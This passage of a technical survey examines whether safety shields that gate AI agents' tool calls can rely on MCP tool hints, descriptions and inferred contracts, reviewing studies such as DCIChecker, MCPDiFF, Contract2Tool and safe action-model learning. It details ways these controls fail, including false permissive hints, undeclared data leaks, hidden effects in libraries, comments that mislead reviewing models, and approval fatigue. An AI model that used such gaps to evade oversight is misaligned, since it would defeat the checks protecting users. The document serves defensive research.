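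Two people checked 60 of the labels without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models about the confirmation step for 58 tools. They felt sure about whether 56 of the tools were destructive, and agreed with the models on 51 of them. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled an action destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools labeled destructive. Yao and colleagues also tested the models on cases with known answers. They edited the confirmation code or hints of 20 real tools and wrote 30 artificial servers, and both models labeled all of these correctly.

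The extractor was much less reliable than the labels. In 40 repositories whose tools the models listed in full, it flagged only 54 of 319 destructive tools. It did not find 131 of the others at all, often because developers had registered them through a wrapper or generated them from a table.

With the missed tools included, an estimated 70% of destructive tools have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive hint, and another 20% have only the hint. The combined 90% is fairly certain (95% interval 82% to 95%), but the split is not, since the interval for the 70% is 43% to 88%. A shield that follows the protocol's defaults would handle most of the 70% correctly, because it would treat a tool without hints as destructive. The dangerous tools in this group are those with a false permissive hint.

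### What hosts do with the hints

For the host side of the study, an AI coding agent traced the default behavior of the 41 hosts (25 applications and 16 kits for building agents). A second agent from another company repeated this for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

Of the 39 hosts where a destructive hint changes nothing, seven ask the user before ordinary calls and 32 never ask. The two exceptions are Codex CLI, which bases the decision on the hints, and Qwen Code, which leaves the decision to a language model.

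A larger survey is consistent with this result. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) classified 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 37.2% have a step that blocks a call until the user approves it. They checked whether the step exists, whereas Yao and colleagues checked whether it is active by default.

According to Anthropic, Claude uses the hints to set permissions, so tools marked read-only can run without confirmation for each call, while tools marked destructive always prompt the user. This gives developers who want fewer interruptions a reason to choose the permissive value.

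### What cautious defaults would change

Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with hosts. If every host followed the protocol's cautious defaults, the tool would still run without approval in 5.4% of these pairs, because it is marked safe and its server doesn't ask for confirmation either. A shield that trusts permissive hints follows the same rule as these hosts, except that it blocks where they would ask, so in the same 5.4% of pairs it would wrongly leave the destructive outcome out of its model. Including the tools that the extractor missed, the share is at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because the calculation assumes that the tools the extractor never found carry no hints, so hosts would ask about all of them.

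A host could also ignore destructiveHint and skip the prompt only for read-only tools. That would catch tools falsely marked non-destructive, but it would produce even more prompts than the milder rule. Under the milder rule, 82.6% of application pairs with a harmless tool would trigger a prompt, up from 32.5%. Those figures cover only harmless tools that the extractor had flagged as suspicious, so they aren't rates for harmless tools in general. In Afsar's random draw, the stricter rule would trigger a prompt for at least 58.8% of tools, because that share has no hints.

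Frequent prompts also make each one less useful. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment described there, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Still, the decline within a session suggests that a shield can't make up for missing declarations by asking a person about every doubtful call. Yao and colleagues counted only whether a human decision was required, so their results don't show whether anyone read the question.

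### Why 5.4% is not an error rate for hints

The 5.4% is the share of destructive tools that are marked safe. A shield needs the share of tools marked safe that are destructive, which also depends on how many tools are marked safe in total. Suppose a registry has 1,000 tools, 100 of them destructive, and 5 of those 100 are marked safe. If 500 tools are marked safe in total, 1% of the permissive hints are false. If only 20 are, 25% are false. The census can't supply the total number of tools marked safe, because it covers remote servers, while Yao and colleagues studied public source code.

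So that the sample represents the registry, each randomly drawn repository counts as about 22 repositories, while each of the 200 most-starred counts as one. Every host counts equally. The result describes combinations of published software. These weights ignore usage, so a tool that nobody uses can count for more than one with a million users.

The selection of tools also affects the figure. The extractor flagged tools partly on the basis of destructive hints, so correctly marked tools were more likely to enter the sample than unmarked ones. The 5.4% is therefore probably too low for destructive tools as a whole, and the rise to at least 10.6% fits that explanation.

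Some of the hints behind the 5.4% may be correct under a different definition of "destructive". Sending a message is additive by the Model Context Protocol's definition, but Yao and colleagues count it as destructive. Anthropic's directory uses a third definition, under which the destructive hint belongs on tools that "modify or delete data".

Measuring a real error rate would require a separate sample for each of the four hints, drawn from tools that carry the permissive value of that hint. Researchers would take the values from the server's own reply to tools/list and judge them by the protocol's definitions. They would need to read each tool's code and also run the tool in a sandbox that records all network traffic and any changes to files and databases. Running a tool without reading its code could miss effects that occur only for some inputs, such as when a dictionary tool contacts its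 outside service only for new terms. openWorldHint deserves particular attention because the 5.4% figure doesn't cover it and rules against leaks depend on it.

Such a study would take a lot of work. The code of remote servers is often not public, and about half of the local servers in Afsar's sample didn't start. The study would also need a large sample. If all n hints in a random sample are true, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so it takes about 300 correct hints to show that fewer than 1% are false.

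A shield's proof holds only if every hint it relies on is true, so even a 1% error rate would be high. With 50 tools and one such hint on each, the chance of at least one false hint would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, if errors were independent. Templates make errors cluster, so the risk for a particular set of tools could be much lower or much higher. An administrator would still have to check the hints on the tools in use.

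## Tool descriptions compared with the code behind them

A tool's description can give more detail than the four hints, such as which database the tool reads or which service receives a file. Descriptions are also more common than hints. But a person or a language model has to translate the prose into a model of the tool, and even a perfect translation will lack any effect that the developer left out of the description.

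Two projects from 2026 compared such documentation with code on a large scale. In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) present MCPDiFF, a program that compares a server's documentation as a whole with its code. DCIChecker, a later program, compares each tool's own description with the code that runs when an agent calls that tool. (DCI stands for description-code inconsistency.)

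### From call chains to a match score

MCPDiFF first parses each source file and records every function and which other functions it calls. It treats functions that no other function calls as entry points. From each entry point, it follows the calls and gathers the functions it reaches into a call chain, so a deletion inside a small helper function appears together with the function that triggers it.

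A language model then reads each chain and writes down what it does, as a set of features. It does the same for the documentation, which means files such as the README that introduces a project to human readers. MCPDiFF turns both sets of features into vectors, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and looks for a counterpart in the documentation for each feature of the code. The score is the share of code features that have one:

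coverage = code features with a counterpart in the documentation / all code features

MCPDiFF ignores features that the documentation mentions but the code lacks, because Li and colleagues were looking for hidden behavior. They ran the program on 10,240 servers from public marketplaces.

| Match | Coverage | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80% to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
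| Partial | 40% to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | below 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues see the security problem in the partial and rare matches, which together make up 13.6% of the servers. A shield would have trouble even with the "mostly" group, because a server with 20 features can leave three undocumented and still score 85%, and one of those three may delete data.

Full matches are less common among popular servers, falling from 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars to 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. Rare matches also become less common, and there are none among the 19 most popular servers. Project size may explain both trends, since a large project has more functions than anyone would list in a README, but also more people reading it. Results also differ by marketplace. Partial and rare matches together make up 22.3% of the servers from MCP Market and 11.3% of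 those from MCP World.

Li and colleagues do not report testing these scores against human judgments. This is a serious gap because similarity of meaning is a poor guide to a tool's effects. "Reads the user's profile" and "updates the user's profile" share a subject and most of their words, but only the second describes a change to the profile.

### One description, two programs

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented tool called query_user_profile, which is described as querying a user's profile information from the database by user ID. They give two possible implementations. The first fetches the user's name and email address, then sets the field last_access to the current time. The second deletes the user's record and returns the status "ok".

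A shield that relied only on the description would model the call as a read that changes nothing. Suppose the rule is that no user record may be deleted without a backup. The second program breaks this rule on its first call, and the shield permits the call because its model doesn't include the possibility of deletion. The agent receives no profile, so it might try another user and delete that record too. The first program can't break this rule, but it would break a rule that the agent must leave the customer database untouched during an audit.

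MCPDiFF's score for the first program depends on how the language model divides the chain into features. If the model lists the reading and the time stamp separately, only one has a counterpart in the description and the coverage is 50%. If it combines them into a single feature, "queries a user's profile and records the access", that may be close enough to the description to count as a full match.

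### Three servers with undocumented functions

The real cases in the study are harder to interpret than the invented one. Li and colleagues report that zerops-mcp, which is documented as a read-only connection to GitHub, has a function, updateUser, that modifies user information. A shield built on the "read-only" description would then rely on a false frame condition, namely that using the connection leaves user information unchanged.

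But public listings of a repository with that name don't mention any such limit. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, describes the server as able to manage files and issues, and LangDB's *Zerops Documentation MCP Server* (2025) also mentions creating pull requests (proposed code changes). Either Li and colleagues examined a different version or server, or their program misread the documentation. If the program misread it, updateUser would still be undocumented, but nobody reading the page would have thought the server was read-only.

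The second server, longport-mcp, connects agents to the Longport brokerage. According to Li and colleagues, its documentation leaves out submit_order and cancel_order, which place and cancel real trades. The MCP Market entry for a Longport server fits this account, since it covers connection methods and network settings but not orders. Other software with the same name does document order functions. The README reproduced in Archestra's *LongPort MCP* states that the server can create, amend and cancel orders, and shows how to start it with a "readonly" option. A package called longport-mcp on PyPI, the main Python package repository, lists cancel_order among its tools. An administrator who looked up "longport-mcp" could therefore find an accurate description of a different program. A declaration is useful to a shield only if it describes the exact version the agent is using, started with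 the same options.

The omission may also matter less to a shield than to a human buyer. A host works from the list of tools rather than the README, and the name submit_order makes it clear that the tool does more than supply stock prices. If the tool's own entry is accurate, the omission in the README doesn't affect a shield built from the entries.

The third server, mcpx-py, is a framework for developing other servers. It contains an undocumented function, killtree, that can end any process on the computer and the processes it started. Li and colleagues warn that an attacker could use killtree to stop critical services, but a function in the code is not necessarily a tool that an agent can call. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) counts 19 reported faults in which a tool in the code failed to reach clients in usable form, and many functions are never meant to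 reach clients. A shield needs a declaration for killtree itself only if the server offers it as a tool, though it also needs information about killtree if another tool calls it.

### DCIChecker's definition of consistency

DCIChecker works with a stricter definition. Let E_claimed be the effects that follow from a tool's description and E_actual the effects its code can have. A consistent tool has to satisfy

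E_actual ⊆ E_claimed,

which means that every actual effect is also a claimed one. Silence counts as denial here, just as it does under the default that nothing else changes.

For possible effects, this definition is nearly the soundness condition. If a tool satisfies it, and a shield's model includes every outcome that the claimed effects could produce, then the model includes every real outcome. How closely the two conditions match depends on how specific the description is about effects. "Modifies the customer database" covers both a new time stamp and the deletion of all customers, so a tool that deletes them would satisfy the definition. A shield could still use this description safely if it interpreted "modifies" in the widest sense, but it would then block the tool wherever a deletion is forbidden.

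For guaranteed effects, the inclusion must be reversed, so that every successful call has every effect the shield assumes. The make_backup tool from the first example, which reports success after writing an empty archive, satisfies E_actual ⊆ E_claimed because a tool never violates that condition by doing less than its description says. DCIChecker separately looks for descriptions that exceed the code, but it defines these as claims to capabilities that don't exist in the code. The make_backup tool does have code for making a backup, but that code doesn't work when the disk is full.

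### Seven kinds of mismatch

DCIChecker sorts inconsistencies into four kinds about a tool's function and three about its side effects. Their consequences for a shield differ considerably.

| Kind | What is wrong | Consequence for a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated function | The code does a different job | Real outcomes may be missing from the model |
| Undeclared function | The code does the described job and something more | Breaks safety if the rule covers the extra effects |
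| Overclaimed function | The code lacks something the description mentions | Breaks safety only if the shield relies on it |
| Vague description | The text doesn't settle what the tool does | Leaves the model undefined |
| Undeclared state change | The code writes where the text implies reading | Breaks safety for rules about changes |
| Undeclared data leak | The code discloses data without notice | Breaks safety for rules about secrets |
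| Undeclared resource use | The code consumes far more than expected | Matters for rules such as a cap on disk space |

One of the data leaks involves a tool described as converting a local PDF file to text, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. The earlier lookup tool had the same error, but here the word "local" would lead even a careful reader to rule out that the tool sends anything out.

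Another tool is supposed to echo a message, but it appends a secret key from the server's settings to its reply. It sends nothing to an outside party. Under the rule that nothing may leave the machine after the agent has read a secret, the call should move the shield's model from *clean* to *tainted*. The model stays in *clean*, so the shield then permits send_mail, whose own declaration is accurate.

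Overclaimed functions are the most common kind of inconsistency, found in 35.4% of the inconsistent tools. Most should be harmless to a shield, which only allows for an outcome that never occurs. Claims about safeguards are the exception. The description of one tool that submits orders to a trading exchange says "a confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution", but the code submits the order at once. If the rule is that no order may go out without approval, a shield that relies on this description will let every order through. MCPDiFF is designed to ignore described features that are missing from the code, so it would not report this discrepancy.

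A tool that does a job unrelated to its description can be useless to the agent without making the shield's model wrong. DCIChecker found one that should return local weather forecasts but fetches exchange rates. Both jobs involve sending a short query to an outside service and reading the answer, so a model built from the wrong description could well contain the right outcomes.

When a tool's description is vague, the shield's designer must either assume the worst or guess that the tool changes nothing. For example, one tool's description reads "Process some data", and its code only inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence. If the designer assumes the worst, the shield will block this harmless tool almost everywhere. Guessing that it changes nothing would be right in this case, but the designer would have no grounds for making the same guess about the next tool with such a description.

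Estimates of how common vague descriptions are depend on the standard used. MCP Playground, a website for developers, reports that Hasan, Li and colleagues examined 856 tools and found that 56% of the descriptions did not state their purpose clearly. DCIChecker classed fewer than 5% of descriptions as mainly vague, but it has trouble recognizing vagueness. It caught only 26 of 40 vague descriptions that its developers had planted, compared with 119 of 120 undeclared side effects.

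### Two opposed questions and an arbiter

DCIChecker analyzed 2,214 servers written in Python and found 19,200 tools. It identifies tools by finding where a server registers them, so it doesn't confuse them with other functions. For each tool, it then collects the function that runs when an agent calls it, along with the project's own helper functions up to a depth of three. It also extracts calls that commonly have side effects, such as network requests and file deletions, and any of their arguments that are fixed in the code.

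DCIChecker sends this bundle and the description to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, in two separate queries. The direct query asks whether the two are consistent, and the reverse query asks whether they are inconsistent. Both use the same seven categories. If the answers agree, including on the category, DCIChecker accepts them. Otherwise, a third query gives the model the reasoning from both answers and asks for a final verdict.

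The wording of the question makes a large difference. On 400 real tools that the developers had labeled by hand, the direct query alone found 47.2% of the 197 inconsistent ones. The reverse query found all of them, but it also flagged 53 of the 203 consistent tools. With arbitration, which 153 tools required, 96.0% of the flagged tools were inconsistent (precision), and 97.5% of the inconsistent tools were flagged (recall).

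This recall doesn't apply to the full collection. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 sampled tools and passed the other half, whereas in the full collection it passed about eight tools for each one it flagged. Five of the 200 passed tools in the sample (2.5%) were inconsistent. If the same share holds for all 15,123 tools that passed, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly flagged about 1,830, for a recall of 83%. Because this estimate rests on five errors, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 94%.

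DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools (9.93%). Another 2,170 had no description to compare, and the flagged share of the remaining 17,030 is 11.2%. Correcting for both kinds of error raises that share to about 13%.

Undeclared side effects account for 24.8% of the flagged tools, or about 473. The actual number is higher, because DCIChecker counts each tool only under its main category. The tool that sends orders without approval, for example, has both an overclaimed function and an undeclared state change. The developers describe eight cases in detail, and five of them combine a functional mismatch with an undeclared side effect.

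### Why the percentages cannot be merged

MCPDiFF found that 13.6% of servers match their documentation poorly, and DCIChecker's corrected figure is about 13% of tools. The similarity is a coincidence, because MCPDiFF scores whole servers and DCIChecker checks individual tools. If a server had 30 tools and one hidden deletion, MCPDiFF could still put it in its second-best group, while DCIChecker would flag one tool out of 30. In DCIChecker's collection, 35.0% of servers have at least one inconsistent tool, but that isn't comparable with the 13.6% either, because one such tool doesn't necessarily give a server a poor MCPDiFF score.

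The two programs also check different texts, MCPDiFF the README and DCIChecker the tool descriptions. The trading server, whose README doesn't mention submitting orders but whose submit_order tool is clearly described, would do badly under MCPDiFF and well under DCIChecker. A server with a thorough README and careless tool descriptions would get the opposite results. Only DCIChecker counts overclaimed functions, its largest category.

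DCIChecker's developers rebuilt MCPDiFF from its published description and ran it on the 197 inconsistent tools in their hand-labeled sample. The rebuilt version flagged 90 of them, while DCIChecker flagged 192. In a set of planted errors, the rebuilt version caught 38 of 40 data leaks and 26 of 40 state changes, but only 11 of 40 overclaimed functions. These results are weak evidence about the original MCPDiFF because a competitor rebuilt it, and they partly reflect the two programs' different purposes. But MCPDiFF is meant to catch state changes, and the rebuilt version missed about a third of them.

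DCIChecker's per-tool figures are more useful for a shield, which needs a declaration for each tool. Their average is a poor guide to a particular installation, though, because the errors cluster. Servers with at least three inconsistent tools make up 8.3% of the collection but contain 60.3% of all inconsistent tools. Inconsistencies on the same server also tend to be of the same kind, probably because the developer reused a template or repeated a writing habit. An administrator who finds one undeclared upload has good reason to look for others on the same server.

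### What a language model's verdict can establish

A person can check an "inconsistent" verdict by finding the evidence in the code, such as the line where a PDF converter uploads files. A "consistent" verdict means only that the model found no inconsistency, so there is no single line to check. The shield's proof depends on "consistent" verdicts being right, and DCIChecker was wrong about 2.5% of the tools it passed in the sample.

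Some of a tool's effects come from code that the model isn't given. DCIChecker doesn't open a tool's external libraries, and 43.3% of the calls it met at its depth limit led into such libraries. It also skips libraries it lists as harmless, including pickle, a Python module that can run arbitrary code when it loads an untrusted file. A hostile developer could hide an effect in any of these places, or add code comments that mislead the reviewing model. Neither program runs the tool, so neither can confirm that a remote server uses the code in its public repository.

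A reviewer could reasonably call the lookup tool's description and code consistent, since consulting an outside dictionary is an ordinary way to get a definition. In DCIChecker's arbitration query, the model is also told to separate significant violations from trivial ones. But whether an outgoing query is trivial depends on the shield's rule, which the model isn't given. It would be better to ask the model whether the code can send data out, regardless of the description.

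A shield can still use the flags to add outcomes to its model, which is safe even if the flags are wrong. The reverse query alone would work better for this than the full procedure. In the hand-labeled sample, it caught the five inconsistent tools that the full procedure had passed, but in doing so it flagged at least a quarter of all the tools that had passed. The shield would keep each flagged tool's suspected effect in its model until somebody had read the code.

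## Contracts inferred from documentation and execution records

Once a misleading description is found, somebody still has to write an accurate declaration for the shield to use. *Contract2Tool* uses a language model to write it as a contract in a fixed format, based on the tool's documentation and records of past calls. Agents do almost as well with these contracts as with hand-written ones. But the contracts are meant for choosing the next useful tool, and a contract that works perfectly for that can still omit the effect that a safety rule depends on.

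### From evidence to a contract

A contract in this system has four fields:

c = (R, E, ρ, k)

R is the required state, the facts that must be available before the call, and E is the produced state, the facts available after it. The third field, ρ, is a risk label such as low, medium or high, and k is an optional cost estimate. For example, a tool that updates calendar entries requires an event identifier and produces the fact that the event is updated. Its risk is high because it changes something outside the conversation.

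The language model receives one of six levels of evidence. The lowest is the tool's name alone. The next three add the description, then the input and output schema, then short documentation. The fifth is traces, which record each call's arguments and result and the state before and after it. The sixth combines documentation and traces.

Language models may phrase the same thing in different ways, but the program that uses the contracts compares exact symbols. A normalization step therefore translates phrases such as "event identifier" into a fixed vocabulary of state variables, and a validation step checks that every variable belongs to it. A shield can get from a contract only the effects that this vocabulary covers. If the vocabulary has no variable for data leaving the machine, for example, the contract can't record that effect, even if the documentation clearly describes it.

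### Choosing the next tool

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses the contracts in a filter for agents with too many tools to choose from. The filter keeps a set s of known facts and has a goal g. It treats a tool as usable if R ⊆ s and assumes that calling the tool changes s to s ∪ E. It then searches for the shortest sequence of calls that reaches g and shows the agent only the first tool in that sequence.

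Suppose a user asks to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The tool update_event needs an event identifier, which search_events supplies, so the filter shows the agent search_events first and update_event second. It never shows delete_event, because that tool isn't on the shortest path.

This example also shows a limit of documentation. Several language models inferred from it that a calendar search produces a list of events. That description is fair for a human reader, but the next tool needs an event identifier, and a contract that specifies only a list doesn't show that the search supplies one. A trace shows the identifier in the state after the search.

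### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark has 100 synthetic tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. Every tool returns a prepared answer, so no real calendar or mailbox ever changes. The first test compares inferred contracts with hand-written ones. It scores preconditions and effects by F1, which combines precision (the share of inferred entries that are correct) with recall (the share of correct entries that the model found). The averages across language models were:

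| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Risk label correct | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Plus description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Plus schema | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Plus documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

Inferred preconditions get a perfect score with documentation, but inferred effects score lower than they do with the tool's name alone, probably because longer texts describe results in human terms, as with the list of events.

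A second test follows the correct solutions through 283 steps and checks whether the filter shows the right next tool. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the filter showed the right tool in 84.1% of steps, no tool in 7.8%, and a wrong one in the rest. With contracts based on traces, it showed the right tool every time. However, the traces came mainly from correct runs of the benchmark's own tasks, so they already contained the links that the test checks.

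Claude Opus 4.8 also had the best exact-match score, 0.77 with documentation and traces combined, so about 23 of its 100 contracts differed from the hand-written ones in some field. None of these differences changed which tool the filter showed. This means that the filter can work with imperfect contracts, but also that the second test can't detect many kinds of error.

In the last test, four language models completed the tasks in 98.0% of runs with the inferred contracts and 99.0% with the hand-written ones, compared with 77.5% when they saw all the tools. The gap between the two kinds of contract comes entirely from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which succeeded in 96% of runs with the hand-written contracts and 92% with the inferred ones. This difference may well be noise, since the same model scored 94% with hand-written contracts in Babu and Iyer's earlier experiments.

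### Why these results do not transfer to a shield

The benchmark counts a task as solved when the goal facts are in the state, regardless of what else has happened. Suppose the registry contained the lookup tool from earlier sections, with a contract that requires a term and produces a definition but omits the outgoing query. Every task that needed a definition would succeed, and the contract would match a hand-written one with the same omission. The benchmark counts premature actions, such as sending a message too early, but these are errors in the order of steps. It does not measure the side effects of correctly chosen tools.

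The filter's state update rule, s ∪ E, is also unsuitable for a shield because the set of facts can only grow. A call to delete_event could add the fact that the event is deleted, but the event's identifier would remain available. A shield that requires a backup before a deletion must track whether the backup still exists. The rule also assumes the frame condition, that a call leaves everything else unchanged, and the procedure never checks this.

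The filter treats the produced facts as guaranteed effects and relies on them after every call. Prepared answers make these guarantees look more reliable than they are. A real calendar search may find nothing, and a shield that assumed it had returned an identifier would be making the same mistake as one that trusts make_backup on a full disk. The contracts have no field for possible effects, which a shield needs to know to block leaks and deletions. The risk label is the closest substitute, but it doesn't specify what could go wrong, and with documentation it was wrong for a third of the tools. The main experiments with the filter ignored risk and minimized only the number of calls, so wrong labels did not affect task success.

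Traces don't fill this gap. They came mostly from successful runs, and tools such as send_email, delete_file and share_file are in the registry as distractors that the agent should avoid. Successful runs therefore provide little or no evidence about the tools that matter most for safety. Even for common tools, a trace shows only the variables that somebody chose to record and the effects that occurred in that run. *Contract2Tool* acknowledges that real traces may lack rare but important behavior, and calls for people to review contracts for high-risk tools. Running a tool under observation, in conditions chosen to bring out its effects, would provide evidence that ordinary logs lack.

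### A high average with one fatal omission

Even with better traces and a richer vocabulary, the contracts would still be hard to score. Suppose an agent has 50 tools with two effects each, and the vocabulary can express all 100 effects. The rule is again that nothing may leave the machine after the agent has read a secret file. Contract set A lists 99 of the effects, omitting only that lookup sends its query out, and adds no false ones. Contract set B misses 20 effects that are irrelevant to the rule, such as marking a message as read. It also wrongly lists 30 harmless tools as possibly sending data out.

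| Contract set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Can the secret leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Yes, through lookup |
| B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 | No |

A shield built on set B would be a nuisance, because it would block 30 harmless tools after the agent has read a secret, but unlike the shield built on set A, it would enforce the rule. The error in set A is also more likely to cause harm than a rate of 1 in 100 suggests. Once the agent has read the secret, the shield blocks every tool listed as sending data out. An agent that still needs outside information will probably use lookup, the only tool that sends data out and is still allowed.

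Possible and guaranteed effects need different measures. Recall must be exactly 1 for the possible effects that a rule forbids, and precision must be exactly 1 for the guaranteed effects that unlock later calls. F1 combines precision and recall, and averaging it over all tools gives a harmless omission the same weight as a dangerous one.

Researchers in automated planning have also found such scores unsatisfactory. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) notes that comparing the text of a learned model with that of the real one may not show how useful the learned model is. It instead compares which actions the two models permit in the same states. For the models in that paper, the precision of the preconditions is always 1, as are the precision and recall of the effects. Only the recall of the preconditions can vary, so the models can err only by forbidding actions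 that would have worked.

### Learning only what the records settle

STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, introduced the idea of describing an action by its preconditions and effects. According to *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (2021), programs that learned such descriptions from experience, including LIVE, EXPO and OBSERVER, appeared in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Most later systems, such as ARMS and LOCM, learned approximate models with no guarantee of safety. In 2008, Walsh and Littman applied this kind of learning to web services, which resemble today's tools. They could limit how many calls would fail before the model was correct, but a shield has to prevent even the first leak, so it can't learn about leaks by trial and error.

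Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, instead learn only from records of successful runs, without any experiments. Their method begins with the assumption that an action requires everything and changes nothing, and each record then corrects this:

learned preconditions = all facts that held before every recorded call

learned effects = all facts that became true during at least one recorded call

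Facts can be negative, such as "no backup exists". Suppose a clean-up tool always erases backups, but no backup existed before any of the recorded calls. The records show no change, so the erasure isn't among the learned effects. But "no backup exists" held before every call, so it becomes a learned precondition, and the model forbids the tool whenever there is a backup. The unseen effect could therefore do damage only when the model forbids the call. A single successful call with a backup present would show whether the tool erases backups. If the backup disappears, the erasure becomes a learned effect. If it survives, the model no longer forbids the call.

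Stern and Juba call a model safe if every action it permits can really run and has exactly the predicted result. For a shield, this means that every real step under a permitted call has a counterpart in the model. A model can fit all the records and still be unsafe. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) gives the example of a model with correct effects but no preconditions, which fits every successful run but permits calls that will fail.

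The guarantee holds however few records there are. The number of records only affects how much the model permits, and with none it permits nothing. Juba and colleagues also generalize from one object to others of the same type, so a record of deleting one file provides information about deleting any file. For a small delivery problem with three actions, they calculate that 324 runs are enough to be 95% confident that the model can solve at least 95% of new problems. In tests on twelve standard planning domains, one or two runs were enough to recover the full model.

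A shield could be more lenient than this method. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) keeps track of all models that fit the records, from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic. When a backup is present, the shield could then treat both keeping and losing it as possible outcomes of the clean-up tool, and block the call only if the rule forbids losing the backup. This would be sound as long as a failed call changes nothing.

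The guarantee rests on several assumptions, and ordinary tools can violate all of them:

- An action has the same effects every time. If lookup contacts its outside service only for new terms, it violates this assumption.
- The records are accurate and show every relevant fact before and after the call. A host's log of tool calls doesn't show what a tool sends out on its own.
- Only the agent's actions change the state. In a shared calendar, other people make changes too.
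- Preconditions and effects are simple lists of facts, without alternatives such as "either a password or a token".
- In the version by Juba and colleagues, each argument of a call refers to a different object. Copying a file onto itself breaks this assumption, but they also give an extended method that can handle such cases.

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. The 2024 paper on conditional effects covers actions whose effects depend on the situation, though the condition must still be among the recorded facts. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends the method to numbers, which are needed to represent a cap on transfers, provided the learning process makes no numerical errors.

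Random effects are a more serious problem, because a backup that survived one clean-up may not survive the next. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, conclude that the strict form of safety is then out of reach. If an effect is absent from n records in which it could have shown up, its probability may still be as high as

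ln(1/δ) / n

where δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With 100 such records and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3%, and an effect that occurs in 3% of calls has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in the next 100. The bound is looser if it has to hold for many facts and tools at once. For 20 facts and 50 tools, their formula divides δ by 2 × 20 × 50 = 2,000, which raises the bound to 10.6%.

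This calculation assumes that the effects of a call occur independently. In *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, Deng and Juba (2026) drop that assumption for actions with only a few possible combinations of effects. But no finite number of records can reduce the bound to zero, so a shield in the strict sense has to keep the unseen effect in its model. The bound can still support a weaker, probabilistic certificate.

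## Specifications obtained by running commands under observation

The traces behind *Contract2Tool* contained little about tools that the agent was supposed to avoid. Caruca, a system presented in October 2025, creates its own traces by running shell commands, which are programs started by typing a line of text, such as `rm` for deleting files. It runs a command many times in a sandbox and derives a specification from what changes, without reading the command's code.

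Many coding agents have a single tool that runs any line of shell code. A shield with only one specification for that tool would have to block it under almost any rule, because the tool can do almost anything. Specifications for individual commands would let the shield permit some lines and block others.

### From a manual page to recorded runs

Caruca works in four stages. In the first, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the command's manual page and writes the syntax in a restricted notation, listing the options, the arguments and the type of each argument, such as a path or an integer. Caruca takes only the syntax from the manual because manuals are usually clearer about which arguments a command accepts than about what it does. A program checks the notation for errors and gives the model up to three attempts.

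The second stage generates invocations, meaning the command with particular options and arguments. For an integer value, for example, Caruca tries −1, 0 and 1. A command with 20 on-off flags has more than a million (2²⁰) possible combinations. Caruca's developers therefore counted the flags and options in about 665,000 invocations from public shell scripts, and found that over 99% had at most two. By default, Caruca tries up to four at a time, which leaves 6,196 combinations of 20 flags, while a limit of two would leave 211.

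In the third stage, Caruca pairs each invocation with different file-system states. A path may be missing, or it may lead to a file, an empty directory or a non-empty directory. Caruca also varies the contents of files, because running a search command shows little about what it does if there is nothing to find.

In the last stage, Caruca runs each pair in a sandbox. Anything the command writes goes into a separate layer on top of the real file system, so that layer holds only the changes. Meanwhile, a program called strace records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things such as open or delete a file. According to Debian's manual, strace works on programs without their source code and without recompiling them. Caruca then discards the layer and starts the next run.

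### The rm command

Ubuntu's manual page for `rm` lists `-r` for removing directories with their contents, `-d` for removing empty directories, and `-f` for ignoring missing files and never asking for confirmation. The syntax specification records these as flags that can be combined, followed by at least one path. (This is an easy case for the language model, since its prompt includes `rm` as one of three worked examples.) Running the combinations on a path p gives these results:

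| Invocation | p is missing | p is a file | p is an empty directory | p is a full directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm p` | Fails | Deletes p | Fails | Fails |
| `rm -d p` | Fails | Deletes p | Deletes p | Fails |
| `rm -r p` | Fails | Deletes p | Deletes p | Deletes p and its contents |
| `rm -f p` | Succeeds, changes nothing | Deletes p | Fails | Fails |
| `rm -f -r p` | Succeeds, changes nothing | Deletes p | Deletes p | Deletes p and its contents |

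Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, describe the same approach and write the result for the last invocation as a precondition and a postcondition:

{ p is a file or directory } `rm -f -r p` { p no longer exists, exit code 0 }

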